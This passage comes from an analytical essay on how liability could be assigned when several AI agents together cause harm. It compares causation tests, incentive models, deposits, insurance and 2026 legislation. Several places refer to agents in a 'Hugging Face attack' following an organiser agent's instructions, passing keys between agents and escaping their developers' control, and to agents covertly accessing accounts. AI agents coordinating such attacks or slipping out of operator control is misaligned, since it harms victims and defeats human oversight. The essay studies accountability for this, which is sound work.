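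Sampling also limits what the logs can show. METR found that PHASEONE[big]'s work had reached nine of the 30 agents in its sample. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. The finding is good evidence that the organiser was influential, but it can't show whether a particular agent outside the sample acted on its instructions.

### Better logs and signed messages

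Developers could close some of these gaps with fairly little work. Chen and colleagues record the task, the structure of the system, and each agent's instructions and tools. For every step, they record which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced, and the inputs and result of any tool call. Their software sits between the agents and the model provider, so it can collect the exchanges without changes to the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also record whatever is needed to restart a run faithfully, including the state of any random number generators, along with the measured rate at which restarted runs match the original.

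These proposals are for developers who study their own systems. Investigating a dispute between firms also requires records from the harmed system. In cases 1 to 3, only the server's owner can record the total load and the point at which the server failed. In case 4, an investigator can determine which command deleted the data from the database's log, if the log has accurate times and identifies the senders. With those records, an investigator could apply the NESS test or the HP definition without rerunning a language model, because the equations describe the server and the database, and the log already contains what the agents did. The investigator would need reruns if the agents' decisions depended on one another.

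Identifying the sender is harder than recording the request. An account name identifies a customer but not which of its agents acted. Certificates like those of the A-corp, or signatures like those some agents improvised in the Hugging Face incident, would help. But a signature proves only that the sender held the key. The agent may have been following another agent's instructions, or it may have inherited the key along with its predecessor's notes. Investigators would need signatures on the messages an agent received as well as on those it sent, and a record of every time a key passed from one agent to another.

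## What each test does to incentives

A penalty prevents the next outage only if it makes taking care cheaper than not taking care, even if complete logs would let a regulator identify every agent that contributed to the last one. Economists judge tests of causation mainly by their effect on this incentive. They call an outcome efficient if it minimizes the combined cost of precautions and harm, so an efficient rule wouldn't make anyone spend $50,000 to prevent a $10,000 loss.

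### Shavell's defence of the but-for test

The but-for test gives a single injurer good incentives. Ben-Shahar's survey of the economic literature, *Causation and Forseeability* (2000), discusses a 1918 case in which a defendant failed to take proper measures against floods, but the flood that came was so severe that those measures would not have stopped it. Such measures are worth paying for only because of the moderate floods they would stop, so excusing the defendant after the severe one removes no useful incentive.

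Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, argued that several injurers may all take care under the test, even if none would be liable when all of them fail to. In case 1, none of the three operators owes anything, because each agent's requests were enough to bring the server down. But suppose each operator could keep its agent's load at a safe level for $20,000. All three should do so, because the $60,000 total is less than the $90,000 loss. If A's operator expects the other two to take care, it also expects that its own agent would be a but-for cause of the full $90,000 if it didn't take care itself, so it prefers to spend the $20,000. The operators of B and C reason in the same way.

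Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own conduct. According to Lando and Schweizer, most economists who study law concluded that overdetermined harm gives no reason to go beyond the but-for test. In 1985, Wright concluded instead that Shavell's theory had failed, because courts do impose liability in such cases.

### Two polluters and a river

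Lando and Schweizer accept Shavell's result but show that a second, worse equilibrium can exist. In their example, A and B can each pollute a river in which C keeps fish. One polluter kills 70 fish and two kill 100. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and stopping costs each polluter 49 units. The table shows A's total cost from precautions and but-for damages.

| | B takes care | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
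| A takes care | 49 | 49 |
| A pollutes | 70 | 30 |

Both should take care, because that has the lowest total cost, 98. The total would be 119 (49 + 70) if only one did and 100 if neither did. When B takes care, A does too, because care costs A 49 and polluting would make A liable for 70. When B pollutes, however, A's pollution kills only 30 more fish, so A pollutes and pays 30 rather than spend 49 on care. The same is true for B, so if both pollute, neither has a reason to stop, and C recovers only 60 of the 100 it loses.

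The polluters even prefer this outcome, since each pays 30 instead of 49. The same thing can happen whenever care costs between 30 and 50. Case 1 is more extreme. Once all three agents are overloading the server, no operator owes anything, so even a tiny saving keeps them careless.

They may not end up there, however. Taking care costs 49 whatever the other party does, while polluting costs either 30 or 70. Someone who thinks the other party is equally likely to do either expects polluting to cost 50, so taking care is slightly better. Lando and Schweizer cite experiments with similar games, in which most people began with the choice that corresponds to polluting but moved towards the safer one over repeated rounds.

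Chance can also weaken the bad equilibrium. *Economics 495*, a class handout by Whitney, gives Friedman's example of two hunters who each have a 10 percent chance of accidentally shooting a man named Carl. If both hit him, neither is a but-for cause and neither pays. But if their shots are independent, both hit him only 1 percent of the time. Each hunter therefore still faces a 9 percent chance of paying for the harm, which equals the risk that a second hunter adds.

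Copies of one AI model differ from independent hunters because a shared flaw can make them all fail at once. If the hunters always hit or missed together, Carl would still face a 10 percent risk, but neither hunter would ever pay under the but-for test. Lando and Schweizer say more generally that the bad equilibrium may disappear when accidents are rare and the risks aren't highly correlated. Since so many agents run on the same few models, the test probably gives their operators weaker incentives than it gives independent hunters. This is an inference from the theory, not from data on how operators behave.

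### Harm that adds up to less than its parts

The river example depends on harm being sub-modular, which means that each polluter adds less damage when the other is also polluting. Harm is super-modular if each party adds more damage when the other is also careless. Lando and Schweizer prove that, for two injurers whose carelessness varies along a single scale, the but-for test can produce an inefficient equilibrium when harm is sub-modular but not when it is super-modular.

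The reason is a matter of adding up. Write h(A, B) for the harm when both are careless, h(A) or h(B) when only one is, and h(0) when neither is. The loss due to carelessness is

h(A, B) − h(0) = [h(A, B) − h(B)] + [h(B) − h(0)]

Under the but-for test, A pays the first bracket, the harm A adds to B's. B pays only h(A, B) − h(A), the harm B adds to A's. Under sub-modularity, that is less than the second bracket, so the two payments don't cover the loss. In the river example, the brackets are 30 and 70, but B pays only 30.

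With super-modular harm, the payments equal or exceed the loss. In the earlier example of two polluting firms, the firms pay 1350 in total under the but-for test with due care, although their carelessness raised the harm by only 1200, from 400 to 1600.

Case 1 is sub-modular because only the first agent adds any harm, and case 3 is super-modular because only the last one does. Case 2 is neither, because the second agent adds the whole loss and the first and third add nothing. But if all three agents send their requests in case 2, nobody is liable under the but-for test, and the operators can again get stuck in that outcome.

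### Why collecting the full loss is enough

Under a negligence rule, only injurers who failed to take due care pay. Lando and Schweizer show that if their payments always cover at least the loss that their carelessness caused, every equilibrium is efficient. They call this the compensation principle. It holds for any number of injurers, and the proof is short:

1. An injurer can always switch to due care, which costs the price of care and brings no damages. In equilibrium, then, its current spending on precautions plus the damages it owes can't exceed the price of due care.
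2. Adding this up over all the injurers, total precautions plus total damages can't exceed the total price of due care.
3. The damages cover at least the loss due to carelessness. Total precautions plus total harm therefore can't exceed what they would be if everyone took due care.
4. Due care, by definition, is the conduct that makes this total as small as possible. The equilibrium must therefore be just as cheap, which makes it efficient.

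In the river example, each polluter owes the average of 70 and 30 under the Shapley value, which is 50. Care costs 49, so each would rather take care. An unequal split would also work. If A owed 60 and B owed 40, A would stop polluting. B would then owe 70 as the only polluter, and would stop too.

The Shapley value qualifies because its shares add up to the loss, and raising any negative share to zero only increases the total. The NESS test also qualifies, as long as the victim can recover the value of any item if at least one injurer was a NESS cause of its loss. Suppose the injurers switch from their actual conduct to due care one at a time. If a fish is dead before the first switch and alive after the last, one injurer's switch must have saved it. That injurer's carelessness was therefore necessary to a set of careless acts sufficient to kill the fish, so the victim can recover its value.

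This result makes the exact division of the loss less important. Lando and Schweizer conclude that even a rough division, such as one based on the amount each injurer discharged, gives efficient incentives for care. Similarly, on the model's assumptions, an operator can't create a careless equilibrium by splitting its agent to lower its Shapley share, provided that the court identifies every agent and that the careless operators together still pay for the whole loss.

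In *Causation Actually*, Dillbary argues against expanding causation because looser tests give people less incentive to take care. He also describes what he calls a tort-fest, in which each additional wrongdoer reduces what the others owe. With a thousand agents in case 1, each operator would owe only $90. But if taking care would cost each operator more than $90, a thousand precautions would cost more than the $90,000 outage, and an efficient standard wouldn't require them. Lando and Schweizer note that Dillbary is concerned with courts that set the standard inefficiently.

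The two sides also disagree about what counts as a but-for cause. Dillbary thinks the but-for test already covers duplicated harm when neither party would have been careless without the other. Lando and Schweizer doubt that it does when the parties act at the same time, because neither knows what the other has done. Their view fits the server cases, where no agent started sending requests because another one had.

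### Why Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value

The NESS test and the Shapley value both satisfy the compensation principle when injurers act simultaneously, so Lando and Schweizer need other reasons to choose between them. They give three in favor of the Shapley value: it satisfies fairness conditions, it can give larger shares to larger contributors, and it takes into account harm that one careless act prevented.

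In one example, a doctor prescribes a lethal drug and a nurse carelessly fails to give it. Under the NESS test, the nurse pays the entire $100,000 for the patient's deterioration, because her carelessness was enough to cause it by itself, and the doctor pays nothing. Under the Shapley value, the nurse's share is negative. If a court raises her share to zero and caps total damages at the loss, the doctor pays the $100,000 and the nurse pays nothing.

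The NESS test already puts strong pressure on someone whose mistake would have been disastrous if the other person had done their job, which is what Lando and Schweizer understandably want. A careless doctor kills the patient and owes $1 million whenever the nurse does her job, and his mistake changes nothing when she doesn't, so across both situations he pays for exactly the harm that his carelessness adds. The example supports the claim that the Shapley value is fairer more strongly than the claim that it gives better incentives.

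### Agents that act in turn

These results apply to injurers who choose without knowing what the others have chosen. If the second injurer knows what the first did, due care may change. Suppose B's operator learns that A has already brought the server down. Holding back B's requests would then achieve nothing, so a careful operator might not bother. Lando and Schweizer suggest that holding the first injurer liable may be enough in such cases. The compensation principle still works when injurers act in sequence if the first act leaves the second injurer's standard of care unchanged, but they don't work out what happens when the standard changes.

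Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, study a chain of choices that starts when a disruption forces one party to cancel a commitment. The party it lets down must then cancel one of its own, and so on. They find that dividing the total loss equally among everyone on the chain generally doesn't lead to the cancellations with the smallest total loss.

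An agent that delegates tasks could reduce its own share of a loss by involving more parties, even if the total loss grows. Suppose an agent can cancel directly with a customer, causing a $60,000 loss that the two of them share equally, or pass the problem through two other agents, causing a $100,000 loss that all four parties share equally. The first option costs the agent $30,000 and the second $25,000, so it chooses the second.

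Gudmundsson and colleagues would fix each party's percentage of the total loss in advance, whichever route the disruption takes, so each party wants the total to be as small as possible. But parties that weren't on the chain also have to pay, which conflicts with the principle that an agent that added nothing owes nothing. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that in some networks no rule can follow this principle, depend only on losses that actually occurred, and still lead to the chain with the smallest total loss. A rule could instead charge each party for the extra loss its choice created, but a court would then have to establish what would have happened on the other routes. The Gudmundsson model also assumes that everyone knows the size of every possible loss before choosing, which seems optimistic for a network of AI agents.

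### Charging more than the loss

Collecting too much does little harm under a well-run negligence rule, because a careful operator pays nothing, however large the penalty. In case 3, for example, each operator could avoid a $90,000 bill by taking due care.

Under strict liability, even careful operators pay, so if a court splits the loss into shares, each operator may take too little care. For example, if a precaution costs $10,000 and reduces the expected loss by $15,000, an operator that bears a third of the loss saves only $5,000 and won't buy it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, buying it would remove the operator's whole share of the liability. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, describe an extensive literature on this dilution of incentives and argue that shared liability can also lead to too much care.

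If a court instead charges each operator the full loss, operators may shut down worthwhile agents. Suppose a server failure causes a $90,000 loss, and there is a 50 percent chance that the server is so fragile that any one agent, however careful, will bring it down. Each of the three operators earns $40,000 from running its agent. Running all three agents is worthwhile because it earns $120,000 and causes an expected loss of $45,000. But if each operator must pay the full $90,000 when the server fails, each expects to pay $45,000, which is more than it earns, and switches its agent off. If they split the loss, each expects to pay $15,000 and keeps its agent running.

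Ben-Shahar reports that Shavell called such excessive liability "crushing". It discourages the activity itself, even if it doesn't make those who continue the activity take excessive care. Ben-Shahar also describes a compromise by Miceli and Segerson, in which each injurer is strictly liable for the difference between the actual loss and the loss that would have occurred if that injurer had been inactive. Any amount collected beyond the actual loss goes to the state. In case 3, the owner would get $90,000 and the state $180,000. But in case 1, each agent's difference is zero, so the agents pay nothing and the rule has the same problem as the but-for test.

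The choice between the two regimes is still open for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a prominent line of scholarship that favours strict or product liability for AI harms. The paper itself proposes a framework based on how people and AI systems interact, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence about the interaction is unavailable.

The difference between the regimes also shrinks when courts make mistakes. If courts sometimes find careful operators negligent, those operators face an element of strict liability, and the crushing effect can return, as Ben-Shahar explains. Courts may well make such mistakes while the standard of care for AI agents remains unsettled, which would be a reason to keep total damages close to the loss even under a negligence rule.

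### Agents that escape detection

The analysis so far assumes that the court finds every careless agent. If some escape, the usual advice is to charge those it finds more. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use the chance of escaping liability to explain when courts should award damages beyond the victim's loss. The standard formula, which *Deterrence and Damages* calls the multiplier principle, sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If an offender has a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty is four times the harm.

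Suppose that investigators have a 50 percent chance of catching each agent in case 1, independently of the others, and that those they catch split the $90,000. The multiplier principle seems to call for doubling the damages. But the owner goes unpaid only if all three agents escape, which has a probability of 1/8. Expected collections are therefore

7/8 × $90,000 = $78,750

Multiplying damages by 8/7 brings the average amount collected back up to $90,000. Doubling them would collect $157,500 on average, because the operators of the agents that investigators catch already pay for the agents that escape. Doubling wouldn't affect careful operators under a perfect negligence rule, but they would pay far too much under strict liability.

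If n agents act and investigators catch each with probability p, the multiplier is

1 / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

| Agents acting | Chance of catching at least one | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/7 |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | about 1.001 |

The multiplier must depend on the number of agents that acted in the particular case. If a regulator set the multiplier at 8/7 for every outage, an agent that overloaded the server by itself would expect to pay only about $51,400 for a $90,000 loss. An operator whose precautions cost $60,000 would prefer to be careless, even if everyone else took care. The regulator also needs to know how many agents acted, including those it didn't catch. In case 1 it could work this out from the server's records, because a load of 300 requests a second implies three agents.

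Without such records, imperfect detection can also distort the causal finding. If investigators find only A, A appears to be the only source of traffic. Removing A seems to save the server, so A looks like a but-for cause of the whole $90,000 loss. The NESS test and the Shapley value would also assign the full loss to A, because both cover only the agents in the model.

If investigators find both A and B, the but-for test clears both, so each operator has a strong reason to expose the other's agent. A regulator that used this test in case 1 would collect money only when investigators caught exactly one agent. The probability of that is 3/8, so expected collections are $33,750. They fall to zero with perfect detection, so the regulator would collect less by investigating more thoroughly.

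When evidence is limited, Schweizer proposes that a court still award the difference between what happened and what proper conduct would have produced, averaged over the situations consistent with what the court can observe. Schweizer reports that this fully compensates the victim and gives efficient incentives, whether injurers act separately or in concert. Under this rule, a court that found only A would have to estimate how likely it was that others were involved.

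### How well the model fits AI agents

Lando and Schweizer's model is about people and firms, so applying it to AI agents requires some inference. Operators or developers usually choose the precautions, so the argument applies to them even if the agents themselves don't respond to penalties.

It is reasonable to assume that three unconnected firms choose independently, but not that a thousand copies under one operator do, because the operator chooses for all of them and can consider their combined effect. The assumption also fails if operators collude. In the river example, two polluters who wanted to minimise their joint bill would pollute under the but-for test, because 60 is less than 98, but not if they had to pay the full 100. Collusion therefore strengthens the argument for collecting the whole loss.

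Due care is harder to define than it appears in the model. Lando and Schweizer define it as the conduct that minimises total costs. In case 3, the server stays up if any one agent holds back, so total costs are lowest when only one operator takes care. In case 2, two operators must take care. No operator can work out by itself whether it should hold back. A common limit would be simpler. In case 2, a limit of 66 requests a second for each agent would keep the total at 198. Until someone sets such a limit, operators may not be able to tell from a negligence rule what they have to do to avoid paying.

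The model also assumes that injurers know how much harm each combination of acts would cause. This is doubtful when agents interact in ways that nobody planned. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that no single agent may be fully responsible for a collective outcome, and that tracing an outcome to the actions behind it is hard even for one agent. An operator that doesn't foresee a harm won't take precautions against it, whatever share of the damages it would owe. But an operator may know that an activity is risky without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Ben-Shahar notes that liability for unforeseen harm can then discourage activities known to carry many such risks and encourage people to investigate those risks. This is probably the best incentive argument for strict liability in the early use of AI agents, but it has to be weighed against the loss of useful agents that strict liability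 would shut down.

The third assumption, that injurers can pay, may be the weakest. Suppose A's operator in case 1 is a company with only $5,000 in assets, and care still costs $20,000. The company has no reason to take care, because carelessness can cost it at most $5,000. The operators of B and C still take care to avoid liability, so they spend $40,000 between them, and A brings the server down anyway. A rule that made careless co-defendants cover the shortfall wouldn't help, because B's and C's operators were careful. The owner would recover $5,000 of its $90,000 loss, even though every causal test would correctly identify A.

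## Penalties that need no individual causal finding

When nobody can establish which agents caused a harm, a court or regulator can apply rules that do not depend on each agent's causal role, although each rule still requires some proof.

| Rule | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | That the defendant wrongfully contributed, but not how much | Any contributor, up to the whole loss |
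| Coordinating-agent presumption | Which agent handed out the work, and that the work led to the harm | That agent's developer, unless it proves otherwise |
| Group charge | That one or more of an operator's agents did the harm | The operator |
| Conduct-based penalty | That someone broke a rule | Whoever broke it |
| Posted funds or insurance | That a covered loss occurred | The fund or insurer, using money from its members |

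### The whole loss from any contributor

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any wrongdoer who contributed to it, and that wrongdoer can then seek repayment from the others. The victim still has to show that each defendant contributed, which in case 1 would fail under the ordinary but-for test but succeed under the NESS test. The victim doesn't have to prove each defendant's share of the loss. That task passes to the firm that paid, which probably has better records.

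In case 1, the server's owner could collect $90,000 from A's operator, which could then recover $30,000 each from the operators of B and C. If C's operator has no money, a court could make A's operator absorb C's share, for a total of $60,000, or split that share so that A's and B's operators each pay $45,000. If B's operator is bankrupt too, A's operator bears the full $90,000, although its agent sent only a third of the traffic. Under proportional liability, each operator owes only its own share, so the owner would lose $30,000 if C's operator were bankrupt.

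*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, gives a starker example in which a company that deployed an AI is 20 percent at fault and the user is 80 percent at fault, but the company pays the entire $100,000 because only it has money. The victim's own fault reduces the claim. If a court found the server's owner 10 percent at fault for never setting a request limit, the owner could collect at most $81,000.

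A firm whose agent delegates work can protect itself by avoiding partners that couldn't pay their share. A's operator can't do that in case 1, because it never dealt with the other two.

*Acting with AI* observes that the debate about AI harms has mostly ignored joint and several liability, along with other ways of distributing a loss, and attributes this to the lack of a principled method for separating each party's contribution to an interaction. That explains why proportional shares have been neglected better than it explains why joint liability has, since joint liability lets the victim recover before anyone has separated the contributions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would divide responsibility according to how far each company's intent shaped the harmful output. This could work if a company deliberately removed a safeguard, but it would give a court little help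 in case 1, where nobody intended an outage.

### A presumption against the coordinator

Srinivasan suggests several rules that legislators could adopt for agents that delegate to one another across companies. One would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer shows otherwise.

Suppose that in case 1 agent A had recruited B and C to collect data from the server. A's developer would owe the $90,000 unless it could show, for example, that B and C had ignored an instruction to limit their requests. That would give the developer a good reason to record its agent's handoffs. But the original case 1 has no coordinator, so the presumption wouldn't help the owner.

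Even when there is a coordinator, the presumption can fall on the wrong company. An operator may have configured the agent to work with careless partners without the developer's knowledge. A large company could also supply the coordinating agent through a subsidiary set up with no assets. In the Hugging Face incident, the most prominent organiser on the message board apparently wasn't a primary coordinator of the attack.

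Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without human review. This suggests that the operator should bear those duties. They also want the parties to allocate responsibility explicitly in advance. Some companies already do, on terms that favour the stronger party. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which of the two companies pays, but it generally doesn't bind a victim who never agreed to it.

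### Charging an operator for all its agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* points to company law as a precedent for handling collective harm, because it places liability on the firm as a single entity instead of on individual employees. If one firm ran A, B and C, the server's owner would only have to show that the firm's agents brought the server down. The firm would owe $90,000, and no one would need to compare the three agents' logs.

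This is probably the simplest rule when one company runs all the agents. The company can also find out which agent went wrong more easily than an outsider can, and it has a reason to look because it is paying. The rule is much less useful for agents from unconnected firms, because the group has no owner to charge. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for legal and technical structures that would treat such groups more like companies. An algorithmic corporation could serve this purpose, but only if the agents' owners had joined one and given it enough money before the harm occurred.

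### Penalties for risky conduct

A regulator can also penalise risky conduct whether or not harm follows, as the police do with speeding. In case 1, a limit of 30 requests a second per agent would keep the total load at 90, below the level at which the server fails. Suppose each operator can comply for $20,000, the cost of care in the earlier example. If the regulator always detects violations, a fine of $25,000 makes compliance cheaper for every operator, whatever the others do. If it detects only half of them, the fine has to exceed $40,000.

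The regulator doesn't have to decide whose requests brought the server down. But the fines would go to the state, so the owner would recover nothing unless a legislature directed the money to victims. The rule may also be badly designed. A limit of 30 requests a second would penalise an operator for sending 100 to a server that could easily handle them, and it wouldn't cover a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated.

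*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the chain of responsibility in a system of many agents may have no unique end, but that evidence of negligent operating policies could shift the blame. A regulator could penalise such policies directly. The AI Agent Accountability Act, the US Senate bill on hacking by agents, would partly do this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators, however, would be liable only if the agent recklessly caused damage or loss, so a prosecutor would still need to prove causation.

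### Posted funds and insurance

Another option is to collect money before an agent can act. Suppose each operator in case 1 has to deposit $30,000 before its agent can use the server, and the owner keeps all the deposits if the server fails. The owner recovers the full $90,000 without proving anything about the individual agents, even if C's operator has since gone bankrupt. An operator with only $5,000 couldn't connect, which prevents it from causing a loss it can't pay for but also excludes small firms with harmless agents.

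| Rule | All three operators can pay | C's operator is bankrupt when the server fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, with C's share spread | Each pays $30,000; the owner gets $90,000 | A's and B's pay $45,000 each; the owner gets $90,000 |
| $25,000 fine for breaking the limit | Each pays $25,000; the owner gets nothing | A's and B's pay $25,000 each; the owner gets nothing |
| $30,000 deposit | Each loses $30,000; the owner gets $90,000 | Each loses $30,000; the owner gets $90,000 |

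The deposits compensate the owner well but can give operators poor incentives. If B's and C's operators take care, A's operator would rather spend $20,000 on care than lose its $30,000 deposit. But if either of them is careless, the server will fail and A's operator will lose its deposit whatever it does, so it saves the $20,000. All three can end up careless, as they can under the but-for test.

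Returning the deposits of careful operators would fix this, but someone would have to determine who had been careful. The remaining deposits might also not cover the loss. If only A's operator had been careless, the owner would keep $30,000 to cover its $90,000 loss. To guarantee full compensation, each operator would have to deposit $90,000.

Insurance ties up less money, and an insurer can charge riskier operators more. The panel that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. But insurers rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, and so many agents run on the same few models that a single flaw could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

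Some funds pay claims without establishing a cause. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60 percent of its awards by settling claims without an official finding on causation. The paper proposes pooled funds for AI to complement fault-based liability. Keeping both makes sense, because a fund financed by a flat levy gives an operator almost no reason to take care.

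### What the law offered in 2026

In 2026, none of these rules was settled law for harms caused by several agents. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for even a single agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. In December, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps, especially in the liability of model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*).

California's AB 316, codified as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The legislature was mostly acting in advance, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316*, knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada, which claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.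 A Canadian tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

Business groups had opposed the bill because they feared it would also exclude evidence about causation and other parties' fault. The final text expressly allows both. In case 1, A's operator can't argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that B and C would have brought the server down anyway. The but-for test therefore still fails under AB 316.

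The statute also does not divide responsibility among firms, and it may be unclear whom it covers. If firm A's agent passes a task to firm B's agent without anyone at A knowing, a court would have to decide whether A "used" B's agent. Srinivasan sees a similar problem in the EU AI Act, which assigns duties to providers and deployers even though neither may be able to see an agent's whole chain of decisions.

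Proposals in Congress would expand liability without fully solving this problem. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). This would help someone injured by one company's use of another's product, but Stone reports no rule for separate products that happen to do harm together. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

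No court appears to have divided a loss among agents from different firms, and the decisions so far each concern one company's systems. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken a federal hacking law by covertly accessing customers' accounts. The Indian Express notes that those agents were acting for human users.

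### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026, is the closest thing to an enforcement action over several agents. It appears to be the first by a US state over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, the latter based partly on misleading statements about safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

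According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California is seeking court orders, repayment of money or profits gained unlawfully, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. No court had ruled on the claims when the report appeared.

The state may not have to show which agents caused the breach, but the size of the penalty will still depend on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $1.75 million if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, $200,000 if it counted each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, and $2,500 if it counted the whole attack as a single violation.

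The case also won't determine how Hugging Face's own losses should be divided. Its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

### Whether to keep individual findings

Fairness is the strongest reason to keep seeking individual causal findings. Without them, a minor contributor can have to pay the share of an unrelated operator that is bankrupt, and a careful operator can lose its deposit because of someone else's agent. Individual findings can also give more precise incentives. Under strict liability or a pooled fund, an operator gets the full benefit of making its agent safer only if what it pays depends on that agent.

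Findings about individual causes also show engineers what to fix. An insurer can pay for an outage without anyone discovering that one model retries failed requests too often, and the next outage may then have the same cause.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing tort law can deal with AI agents after some targeted changes. He compares uncertainty about what an AI caused with medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether different treatment would have helped. The comparison works well for one agent with an uncertain effect, but less well for case 1, where every operator can point to the other two even if the court knows exactly what happened.

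*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging a developer by the AI's characteristics at deployment, and a user by what they did given those characteristics. A court might then need to reconstruct less of the incident to make individual findings. But this divides responsibility between the developer and user of one AI, so the court would still have to divide the loss among A, B and C.

The main argument against relying on individual findings is that they are expensive and often wrong. Automated methods still misidentify the decisive step in at least half of the logs on the main benchmark, and a victim may wait years for an answer. Under a clear negligence standard, operators have good incentives as long as the careless ones together pay for the whole loss, even if it is divided roughly. Requiring individual proof can also let an operator benefit from keeping bad records, since it may escape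 liability if nobody can reconstruct what its agent did, and a group charge removes that advantage.

Investigators can find out what went wrong even if no one is penalized. METR investigated the Hugging Face agents without deciding what anyone owed, and companies may be more open with investigators whose findings don't determine how much the companies have to pay.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. A legislature could limit joint liability to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds, say, 25 percent. That would protect the company in the mock-juror example, but a court would then have to work out each defendant's share.
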